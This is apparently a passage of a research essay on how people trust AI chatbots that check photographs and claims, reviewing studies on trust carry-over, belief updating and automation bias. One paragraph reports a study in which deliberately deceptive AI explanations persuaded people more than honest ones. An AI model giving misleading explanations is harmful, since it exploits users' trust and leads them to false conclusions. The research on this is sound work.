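In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) report a loosely similar pattern in software work. The length of task that the leading model completes 50% of the time rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 16 hours with Anthropic's Mythos, but the length completed 80% of the time remained about a fifth as long. They also found that GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro could not reliably build a small app for practising chess endgames in one attempt. The models could program a working board but often set up invalid positions.

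Gans distinguishes a *blind* user, who has to rely on the AI for every task or none, from a *calibrated* user, who can see how large the error is likely to be on each task. A calibrated user can benefit even from a system too unreliable for blind use, by using it only for tasks where it works. In the earlier example, a user who sends System B only written claims has part of this advantage. The advantage shrinks as the system improves, because there are fewer bad answers to avoid.

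Users can also learn where a system works by trying it and checking the results, but this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. They may miss improvements in areas they have learned to avoid. Someone who gave up asking chatbots about photographs in 2025 would not discover that a newer one could answer such questions well.

The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that a user's questions span the whole range of tasks. People whose questions cluster where an AI is strong would have a better experience than the model predicts. Users can also easily tell text from pictures, so they could learn a single rule about how an AI's competence differs between the two. It is much harder to predict which pictures an AI will get right. In the Tow Center test, Perplexity's Pro Search mode got only the Valencia flood photograph right, and nothing obvious about the photograph would have helped a user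 predict that.

### What a good description seems to promise

None of these experiments asked people to predict how well a chatbot checks photographs. Dreyfuss and Raux excluded mathematics problems that depended heavily on pictures, because ChatGPT could not yet process images. The closest evidence comes from *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), in which participants rated an AI that looked for people in images. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed a barely visible person, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy for a human to see, which is consistent with human projection.

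If people apply the same reasoning to AI verifiers, a good description of a photograph will lead them to expect too much. A person who can describe a photograph well can usually also tell whether a caption fits it. A user who reads a chatbot's accurate description of a photograph of a flooded street may therefore assume that the chatbot would have noticed any error in the caption.

*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) reports that vision-language models still often miss small but important mismatches between an image and a description, such as a wrong object, number or spatial relation. In *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026), even strong commercial models struggled with the task of detecting an error in a caption, explaining it and locating the evidence in the image.

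The comparison with people is also less helpful for place and date, which a photograph may not show at all. People who judged NewsCLIPpings pairs without a search engine missed most of the false ones, although they could presumably have described the pictures well. A user who thought about this would expect little from a chatbot that had only looked at the picture, but the chatbot's reply may not reveal whether it did anything more.

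Projection could also make people trust a chatbot too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. One group saw answers that misunderstood the question in a way a person might, and the other saw answers that misunderstood it in a way few people would. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, although the chatbot's answers were mostly very good. A user who saw Grok place the Valencia flood in Venice might likewise stop asking it about written claims that it would have judged correctly.

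An impressive success could also mislead users. Few people can name the street in a stranger's holiday photograph, so under human projection, a user who sees a chatbot do it has reason to think it is very good with pictures in general. But o4-mini-high, the best model in Bellingcat's first geolocation trial, raised the most false alarms in the Tow Center test, even though recognising an ordinary news photograph as genuine seems much easier than naming the street.

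## Whether trust carries over from one task to another

Someone who has asked a chatbot about many written rumours but never about a photograph still has some expectation of how well it will handle one. That expectation may come from how the chatbot did on the rumours, which is trust carry-over, or from a separate idea of how well computers read pictures. Vafa and colleagues' human generalization function describes this kind of inference from one question to another, while carry-over concerns whole tasks. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators were working on a similar problem long before chatbots, because a cockpit or control room contains many automated aids and some work better than others.

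### One bad gauge

An operator using several automated aids may judge each by its own record (*component-specific trust*) or judge them together, so that a fault in one changes how far the operator trusts the rest (*system-wide trust*). Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested which is more common by having 36 people watch two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had an automated aid that diagnosed failures, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants could follow or ignore the aids' advice.

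Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system, instead of learning to follow the better one and be wary of the other. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the aids in this work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and that an unreliable aid lowered trust even in a perfect one.

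With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, and steering the drone left participants little attention for judging each aid separately. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and dropped the steering task. Their faulty aid missed real failures instead of raising false alarms. The result was similar, and it also held in a later experiment with eight gauges, only one of which had a 70% reliable aid. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) found that information and feedback about the aids improved performance in a four-gauge task, but that participants still largely treated the aids as one system.

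Older experiments had suggested the opposite. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which one of three subsystems sometimes failed. Trust in that subsystem could fall without affecting trust in the other two. Lopez, Watkins and Pak point out in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (2022) that these experiments ran over several days, while most experiments that found system-wide trust gave people much less time with the system. Operators may learn to judge each aid separately if they use them for long enough.

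An experiment by Lopez and colleagues shows that a fault in one part of a system can raise trust in the others. Their 82 students used a simulated smart home whose voice assistant adjusted the lights in four rooms. The assistant worked perfectly for 12 rounds, then began failing 40% of the time in the living room only. Average trust in the living-room lights fell from 47 to 21 on a 100-point scale, while trust in the other three rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. When each room had an assistant with its own voice, trust in the three good rooms did not change significantly. Lopez and colleagues read the rise as a form of system-wide trust, but participants may have noticed, by contrast, how well the other rooms worked. The initial rating of about 46 was very low for lights that had never failed. In both versions, participants went on to use the living-room automation less, so they distinguished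 between the rooms in how they acted.

The gauge experiments are an imperfect guide to chatbots. Their aids all did the same job on similar instruments, so a fault in one was a reasonable warning about the next. But chatbot users can easily see that a photograph differs in kind from a written claim. The experiments also mostly measured how failures lower trust, whereas the worry about AI verifiers is that their success with text will raise people's trust in their ability to check pictures.

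### Three tasks with one assistant

An experiment with a single AI assistant and several tasks comes closer. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, recruited 240 US adults to work through three tasks of ten rounds each, or 7,200 rounds in all. The researchers had written the assistant's answers beforehand to fix its accuracy:

- 30% at judging whether a sentence was grammatically correct
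- 60% at planning a one-day trip
- 90% at answering everyday questions about pictures

Each participant did all three tasks in a random order. In every round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. Before each task and after every round, they estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI's next answer would be right.

If people started afresh with each task, their first estimate on a new task would not depend on their last estimate on the old one. The researchers tested this with a regression on the 480 occasions when a participant moved to a new task:

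*b*<sub>start</sub> = *β* *b*<sub>end</sub> + task + position + person + error

Here *b*<sub>end</sub> is the participant's belief at the end of one task and *b*<sub>start</sub> is the belief at the start of the next. The other terms account for which task is starting, whether it is the second or third, and how optimistic the person is in general. The coefficient *β* would be 0 if no belief carried over and 1 if each extra point carried over in full. The estimate was 0.296, so a participant who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next about 3 points more confident. A simpler regression without the term for the person gave 0.43.

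Participants also had no clear view in advance about which task would suit the AI. When the regression also controlled for AI literacy and how much participants liked thinking hard, those starting with the picture task expected the AI's accuracy to be only 2.5 points lower than those starting with grammar did. Chance could easily explain this difference, although the AI's actual accuracy on the two tasks differed by 60 points.

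### How slowly beliefs change

A poor starting belief does little harm if people correct it quickly. Biswas and colleagues compared participants with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Such a person treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations, *n*<sub>0</sub>. After the AI's *t*-th answer on a task, the belief should change by

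(*f*<sub>*t*</sub> − *m*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) / (*n*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

where *f*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *m*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is what the belief should have been just before. The steps shrink as *t* grows, because each new answer is a smaller part of all the evidence.

To estimate *n*<sub>0</sub>, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Under Bayes' rule, those two beliefs differ by 1/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1). For example, if someone would move from 80% to 82% after a right answer and to 73% after a wrong one, the difference is about 9 points, so *n*<sub>0</sub> is about 10.

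Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as they should have under the formula. Suppose a user's starting belief is 0.80, with a weight of 10 observations, and the AI then makes five errors in a row. The starting belief counts as 8 successes out of 10, so Bayes' rule gives 8/15, or 0.53, after the fifth error. A user who takes half of each step only drops to 0.67.

| Errors seen | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief with half of each step |
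|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The estimate of one half depends on participants' answers about imaginary outcomes. A user who followed Bayes' rule exactly but gave the starting belief a weight of 25 would also be at 0.67 after five errors (20/30). People may therefore update by the right rule but hold their first impressions more firmly than they realise. Many participants also could not answer the imaginary questions consistently, and under the strictest checks the researchers could use only 3,430 of the updates. Looser checks gave similar results, between 0.47 and 0.49. Under either explanation, a false expectation about pictures would persist after several visible mistakes.

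### How much of the belief comes from experience

The coefficient of 0.3 may overstate how much people apply what they learn from one task to the next. Someone who likes AI will probably rate it highly on everything, and that alone would link the two beliefs. In the same experiment, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started tasks with beliefs 8.4 points higher. The regression's term for the person should account for some of this, but perhaps not all. When Biswas and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, the coefficient dropped to 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

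That figure is probably too low, because each participant supplied just two starting beliefs, for the second and third tasks. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it high as well, because beliefs move slowly. Their starting belief for the third task then tends to be lower than for the second, even though it follows a high finishing belief, and this makes carry-over look weaker than it is.

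The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner comparison, because chance decided whether the assistant a participant used just before trip planning had been right 90% or 30% of the time. In a regression that included the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task but not the participant's stated belief, each extra point of accuracy raised the starting belief on the next task by 0.088 points. The full 60-point difference in accuracy therefore raised it by about 5 points. Experience on one task had a statistically clear but small effect on what people expected on the next.

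Small differences in belief also made little difference to what people did. The user in the opening example believes a chatbot is 85% accurate, based on written claims, but it gets only 45% of pictures right. If that user had instead come away from text believing it was 45% accurate, their starting belief about pictures would be about 12 points lower, using the larger carry-over estimate of 0.3. Carry-over would then explain 12 of the 40 points by which the user overestimates the chatbot's accuracy on pictures, and the other 28 would need another explanation, such as general optimism about AI.

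Given how beliefs related to choices in the experiment, those 12 points would raise the chance of letting the AI answer from 50% to about 55%. In the picture task, where beliefs mattered least, the chance would rise to about 53%. These are correlations, and a user deciding whether to repost a photograph may behave differently from a participant playing for a small bonus. But carry-over of this size could not be the main reason people accept wrong verdicts on pictures.

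### When carry-over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat a coefficient of zero as the rational benchmark, which is too strict. Participants believed that the same AI was doing all the different tasks, and a good result on one task is some evidence that the AI's makers are competent. A similar objection applies to a study by Rice and colleagues, who randomly assigned 94 people to imagine either an uneventful flight or one on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. The second group trusted the autopilot and the landing gear less. The researchers count this as system-wide trust, but a passenger who saw the masks drop by mistake might sensibly wonder how well the airline maintains the rest of the aircraft.

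How much trust should carry over depends on how strongly accuracy on the two tasks is correlated across AI systems. Let *ρ* be that correlation, and suppose for simplicity that accuracy varies equally widely on both tasks and follows a bell curve. If a system is *d* points better than average on the first task, a rational user should expect it to be *ρd* points better than average on the second. A coefficient of 0.3 would be right if the correlation were 0.3. Participants could not know that the researchers had assigned the accuracies.

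The formula also shows where carry-over goes wrong. Suppose that chatbots on average get 80% of written claims and 45% of pictures right, and that a user finds one that gets 90% of written claims right. With a correlation of 0.3, the user should expect it to get 45 + 0.3 × 10 = 48% of pictures right, only 3 points above average. A user who doesn't know the 45% average and assumes a figure near 90% will be about 40 points too high. This error comes from lacking a separate starting point for pictures, so reading the chatbot's record on text more cautiously would barely help.

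People seem to adjust their trust for how alike two tasks are. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a robot succeed or fail twice at a household task, such as picking up a bottle or moving to a door, and then rated their trust in it on other tasks from 1 to 7. Their trust in the robot on tasks of the same kind differed by only 0.28 points from their trust in it on the task they had watched, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of the other kind. Watching the robot still changed their trust in it on the other kind of task, but by less.

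One of the models that Soh and colleagues built to predict these ratings is itself Bayesian. It places tasks in a space where similar ones lie close together, and the influence of a result falls with distance roughly as

exp(−*d*²)

where *d* is now the distance between the tasks. At a distance of 0 the influence is 1, at a distance of 1 it is 0.37, and at a distance of 2 it is only 0.02. A person who learned in this way would carry trust over between tasks without making any error of reasoning, provided that the distances were right.

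A chatbot makes it hard to judge how similar two tasks are. The user types "is this true?" into the same box and gets the same sort of reply, so checking a caption may feel much like checking a rumour. But checking the caption may require a reverse image search, which the chatbot may not run. Trust also spreads more readily from a success to easier tasks than to harder ones. In a driving simulation, trust in easier tasks ended up 1.25 points from trust in the observed task, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. A user who thinks that looking at a picture is easier than researching a rumour would therefore be especially likely to extend trust from text to pictures.

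### From strong text to weak pictures

Nobody in the three-task experiment went from a strong text assistant to a weak picture assistant, because the AI was always 90% accurate on pictures. Participants who came to the pictures from grammar had just seen it get seven out of ten answers wrong, which is worse than guessing at random whether a sentence is correct. The single coefficient of 0.3 averages over moves from weak to strong tasks and from strong to weak ones, so it would apply to AI verifiers only if good experiences carried over as strongly as bad ones.

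An AI's successes on one task may affect people's trust in it on other tasks less than its errors do. Vafa and colleagues found that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change what people expected on other questions. The gauge experiments were also about faults. Erlei and colleagues found that when an AI made a systematic mistake in one of two unrelated prediction tasks, people let it make fewer decisions in the other.

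The best evidence on whether trust carries over from a task AI does well to one it does less well comes from a study of languages. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, asked people to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund with an AI writing assistant, one in English and one in Spanish. Language models generally work better in English. People who used the Spanish assistant first relied less on the English one afterwards. The study found only moderate evidence that people who started in English then used the Spanish assistant more. Both assistants wrote text, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether trust carries over from text to images.

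In a study by Pareek and colleagues, which Biswas and colleagues summarise in their 2025 paper, people classified familiar and unfamiliar items with help from an AI. Their trust in the AI on the unfamiliar items depended on how it had done on the familiar ones. Users of AI verifiers may be in the same position. They can sometimes tell whether a chatbot has correctly judged a written claim about their own town or profession, but few can recognise an error about where a stranger's photograph was taken.

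The three-task experiment is a mild test because participants saw the correct answer after every round and could unlearn a false expectation within minutes. People who ask Grok about a post rarely find out whether it was right. Suppose again that a user starts at 0.80 with a weight of 10, and that the chatbot judges ten pictures and gets four right. With feedback, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to 12/20, or 0.60, and a user who moves half as far ends at 0.70. If nobody points out the six errors and the user counts all ten verdicts as right, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 18/20, or 0.90. Without correction, even a small amount of carry-over could last.

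The picture task also differed from verification because it tested general knowledge about what a picture shows rather than where a photograph came from.

Expectations can also pass from one product to another. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser for the first time. Nearly all already had their own ways of phrasing requests, mostly learned by trial and error on other chatbots, and these often contradicted one another. The interviews suggest that people asking their first question about a photograph have usually used AI before, even if the chatbot is new to them. They didn't measure accuracy or how far anyone's trust was justified.

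### Users who tell tasks apart

When researchers ask people directly, people report different levels of trust for different tasks. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted ChatGPT on each of eleven tasks. The table lists five of these tasks, with the correlation between trust on each task and overall trust in ChatGPT.

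| Task | Average trust | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

The highest correlation is only 0.31, and the correlations would be higher if one general attitude determined all the ratings. However, single answers on a five-point scale are noisy, which lowers correlations, so a general attitude could still play a larger part than it appears to from the table.

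The low rating for finding sources was deserved, since chatbots were known for inventing references. One student told Bouyzourn and Birch that they had trusted ChatGPT to gather information until a search showed that some of its references did not exist. This is component-specific learning, and it depended on a check that anyone can make. But the student also concluded that ChatGPT was unreliable in "more complex situations", which goes well beyond references. The survey had no question about pictures. Two-thirds of the students were in computer science, and they may distinguish between tasks more carefully than most people who ask Grok about a post.

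Trust can carry over between tasks even if users rate a chatbot differently for each one. A student can trust ChatGPT less for sources than for summaries, and still trust it a little more for both after a good week with summaries. A coefficient of 0.3 is easily consistent with this. The survey is mainly evidence against the stronger idea that users see a chatbot as equally good at everything.

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues is weaker evidence against carry-over than it may seem. It found no significant difference in bids between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones, but participants watched the tool draw diagrams and then bid to use it for more diagrams, so the experiment did not test whether trust carries over to a different kind of task. The estimated difference was about 1 cent, with a margin of error of roughly 2 cents, so the true difference could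 still be 3 cents, which is how much two additional errors lowered bids.

In an exploratory analysis of the same experiment, among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five failures on simple diagrams did lower bids significantly more than five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people with weaker expectations of AI react more to errors that a person would not make. They leave the transfer of trust between domains such as writing, mathematics and diagrams to future work.

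A direct test for AI verifiers would start with a written-claims task, with a chatbot randomly assigned to be good or bad, and then give everyone the same weak picture-checker. The researchers would ask people how accurate they expect it to be before the first picture, then count how many wrong verdicts they accept, without revealing the correct answers. None of the experiments above has this design. If text accuracy were 90% in one group and 30% in the other, the three-task experiment suggests that expectations for pictures would differ by about 5 points. Assuming that individual expectations have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 225 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Any difference in how many wrong verdicts people accept would probably be smaller and take many more participants to detect.

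## Why people accept a wrong verdict

Someone can accept a chatbot's wrong verdict on a photograph without thinking highly of its ability with pictures. Trust carried over from its work with text probably changes few such decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems, could change more. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before chatbots existed.

The bias produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contrary evidence. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid didn't point it out. A user who denounces a newspaper because Grok placed its photograph in Yemen makes a commission error. A user makes an omission error if they ask whether AI made a picture, are told that it is authentic, and so overlook the false date in its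 caption.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied both errors in pilots on simulated flights. They attributed such errors to people using the aid's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The other half, the comparison group, had no automation.

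The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students who had the monitor knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka doesn't report the last figure for the unaided group separately, but the totals imply that it was about six.

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
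|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| 88 on which the monitor was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the monitor did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |

Students with the monitor followed almost four of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still scored higher overall than those without it, because the monitor was right far more often than it was wrong. A related paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), states in its abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it. In the NASA report, participants without the monitor did better only on the events where it failed.

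On average, the students estimated that the monitor's directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore rely too much on a system even when they underestimate its accuracy, so telling users how accurate a chatbot is with pictures might not stop them from accepting its mistakes.

### Effort, deference and attention

One explanation is that following an aid saves effort, which can be a sensible choice. Let *b* be the accuracy that a user expects, *L* the harm from accepting a wrong verdict, and *k* the cost of checking. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth making when

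(1 − *b*)*L* > *k*

Suppose that accepting a wrong verdict is five times as bad as having to check a verdict. A user who expects 85% accuracy won't check, because the expected harm of not checking is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, compared with 1 for checking. If the user knew that the chatbot gets only 45% of pictures right, the expected harm would be 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, and the user would check. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a related mathematical model of work, in which people who overrate an AI put in too little effort of their own. Over some range, a more capable AI can then reduce what the person and the AI achieve together.

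Saving effort doesn't fully explain the students' behaviour. Checking a directive took only a glance at a gauge. The two groups reported equal effort, and the students with the monitor tracked the target no better, so they don't seem to have put any saved attention into tracking.

Another explanation is deference, in which people treat the aid as better informed or as responsible for the decision. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that following the monitor made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the events. These correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. But the students reported these beliefs afterwards, and some may have been justifying what they had done.

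Divided attention may also contribute, because the joystick task ran continuously. In a second experiment, Skitka had some students work in pairs, with both responsible for monitoring. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, though that person also had multiplication problems to solve.

People can follow a wrong directive because they never look at the gauge, because they look without taking in the reading, or because they read it correctly and decide that the computer knows better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that people can accept a wrong answer even with the evidence in view. Participants classified pictures made of dark and light cells. When 60% of the cells were dark, people working alone misclassified 4% of the pictures. People who had an AI that gave the wrong answer on these pictures, and no warning that it could be wrong, misclassified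 35%.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

Expertise offers only limited protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned standard categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists categorised correctly. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

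| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but only five took part. The differences between the last two columns also combine the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right without AI, each effect would be about 30 percentage points. The experiment can't separate the two effects because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers didn't compare these results with reading without AI.

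*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is another example of the omission error, here among experienced professionals reading images.

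The AI's false alarms did not increase commission errors. When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy patient, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had also marked areas on that mammogram, but with suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured readers.

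Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less actively at the cancers the AI had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the missed cancers to this. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers caught fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't flagged it.

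The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors, and readers always worked without AI first. The results therefore show how readers responded to mistakes, but not whether AI does more harm than good in a clinic. Other studies found benefits. RSNA reported in 2025 that 12 radiologists examining 150 women's mammograms were more accurate overall with AI, and Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists. AI could help radiologists overall and still cause serious harm in the cases it gets wrong, as in the cockpit experiment.

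### News headlines with a chatbot's verdict

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,159 people in the United States. Participants saw 40 political news stories, half of them true, each with a headline and a picture. Some groups also saw a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5, a model that handled only text. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

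ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming only three. It called four false and was unsure about 13.

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed it was 12.75 percentage points lower than in a group that saw no fact-checks. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, though this result rests on only two headlines. The unsure replies often began by saying the event was possible, which some readers may have taken as support.

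ChatGPT's correct verdicts did not significantly change belief, so its fact-checks overall didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by about 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. The difference may therefore be due more to the content of the fact-checks than to who wrote them. The model is also very old, and Renault and colleagues got better results with newer ones.

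Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts. Those who chose to see them were much more likely to believe false headlines, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled the headlines false. People may have opened the verdicts for headlines they already found plausible, so this does not show that the verdicts caused the belief.

### Reasons that sound right

A chatbot usually explains its verdict, and the explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In an experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than deceptive verdicts without explanations, and more than honest explanations. The researchers designed those explanations to mislead, but a chatbot that has confused two photographs also gives its reader a plausible argument for a false conclusion.

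Whether an explanation leads people to accept a wrong verdict seems to depend on the type of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses earlier fact-checking studies in which fluent summaries persuaded people of wrong conclusions. In the paper's own experiment, the explanations identified relevant parts of the evidence and described how those parts had contributed to the AI's verdict or certainty. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation.

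That is encouraging, but it depends on whether users can judge the evidence, and selective quotation could still mislead them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that explanations and links to sources have reduced over-reliance in some studies, although few participants inspected the sources. When the claim is about a photograph, a reader who skips the link has little besides the explanation to judge it by. An explanation may describe a licence plate or a style of roof accurately and still lead to the wrong city.

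### Counting the answers people change

Someone who agrees with an AI's wrong answer might have given the same answer alone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with 78.2% of a language model's wrong answers when they saw no explanation or sources. But the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study answered correctly, so many participants would probably have been wrong without the model.

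A two-step design separates influence from coincidence. In a deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues, which *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reanalyses, participants judged a video, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. For questions with two possible answers, this kind of experiment gives two useful rates:

- *w*, the share of correct first answers that people abandon when the AI is wrong
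- *r*, the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right

Over-reliance shows up in *w*, and 1 − *w* is how often people rightly reject a wrong verdict. The share of correct advice that they wrongly reject is 1 − *r*. Let *a* be people's accuracy before they see the AI's answer, and *q* the AI's accuracy. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, and nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, final accuracy is

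*a* + (1 − *a*)*qr* − *a*(1 − *q*)*w*

Suppose people are right half the time on their own and switch to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. The table gives the results for 100 written claims and 100 pictures, using the AI's accuracies from the opening example (85% on written claims and 45% on pictures).

| | Claims | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 50 | 50 |
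| Wrong answers corrected | 34 | 18 |
| Right answers abandoned | 6 | 22 |
| Right at the end | 78 | 46 |

Users treat the AI the same way on claims and pictures, and end up agreeing with 90% of its wrong verdicts in both cases. Yet they gain 28 correct answers on claims and lose four on pictures. The gain on claims comes from the AI's accuracy, so reporting only that gain would hide the over-reliance.

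An experiment by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, has the two steps but can't measure *w*. Over a month, 67 people judged pairs of headlines and images, discussed each with GPT-4o and judged it again. They changed their answer in 81% of conversations when it was wrong at first, and kept it in 98.7% when it was right. But the researchers had tested the system on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so it always argued for the correct answer. The 98.7% therefore doesn't show that people can resist a mistaken chatbot.

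When participants judged new items without help immediately after the AI sessions, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Using the AI may have made people worse at spotting fakes, and so less able to catch a chatbot's mistakes. However, everyone in the study used the AI, so the decline could also reflect tiredness or boredom.

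In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with advice, supposedly from either an AI or people. The advice was right for 40 faces and wrong for the other 40. In the AI group, participants' answers matched the advice on average for 30.5 of the faces with correct advice and 17.9 of those with wrong advice. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, following it more when it was right.

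But people who ignored the advice would also agree with it more often when it was right. The researchers' baseline accuracy for people judging without advice is 67%. At that rate, people giving their own answers would agree with correct advice on 26.8 of 40 faces and with wrong advice on 13.2 of 40. AI advice raised agreement above these levels by 3.7 faces when it was right and by 4.7 when it was wrong. Participants seem to have moved slightly towards the advice whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy stayed at about the baseline.

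### Rejecting a correct verdict

People also reject good advice. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) truthfully told participants that an AI was right on 90% of faces, but with its help they were right only 65% of the time. They would have scored 90% by always following it. If the AI was right on exactly 90% of the faces they saw, they must have rejected between 28% and 39% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its mistakes they caught. Even in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists chose a different category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was correct.

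Rejecting a correct verdict can do as much damage as accepting a wrong one. A user who dismisses a chatbot's correct warning that a photograph is old may share the photograph as news. A campaign that only lowered trust in chatbots would lead people to accept fewer wrong verdicts but also to reject more correct ones, and it would do the most harm where chatbots are most accurate.

An image's appearance can also affect whether people accept a verdict about it. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, 292 people in Britain judged disinformation images and then saw a detector's correct verdict. They relied on the verdict to revise their answers to a degree that depended partly on how realistic the image looked. Changing people's minds about a convincing fake may therefore be hard even with a perfect detector.

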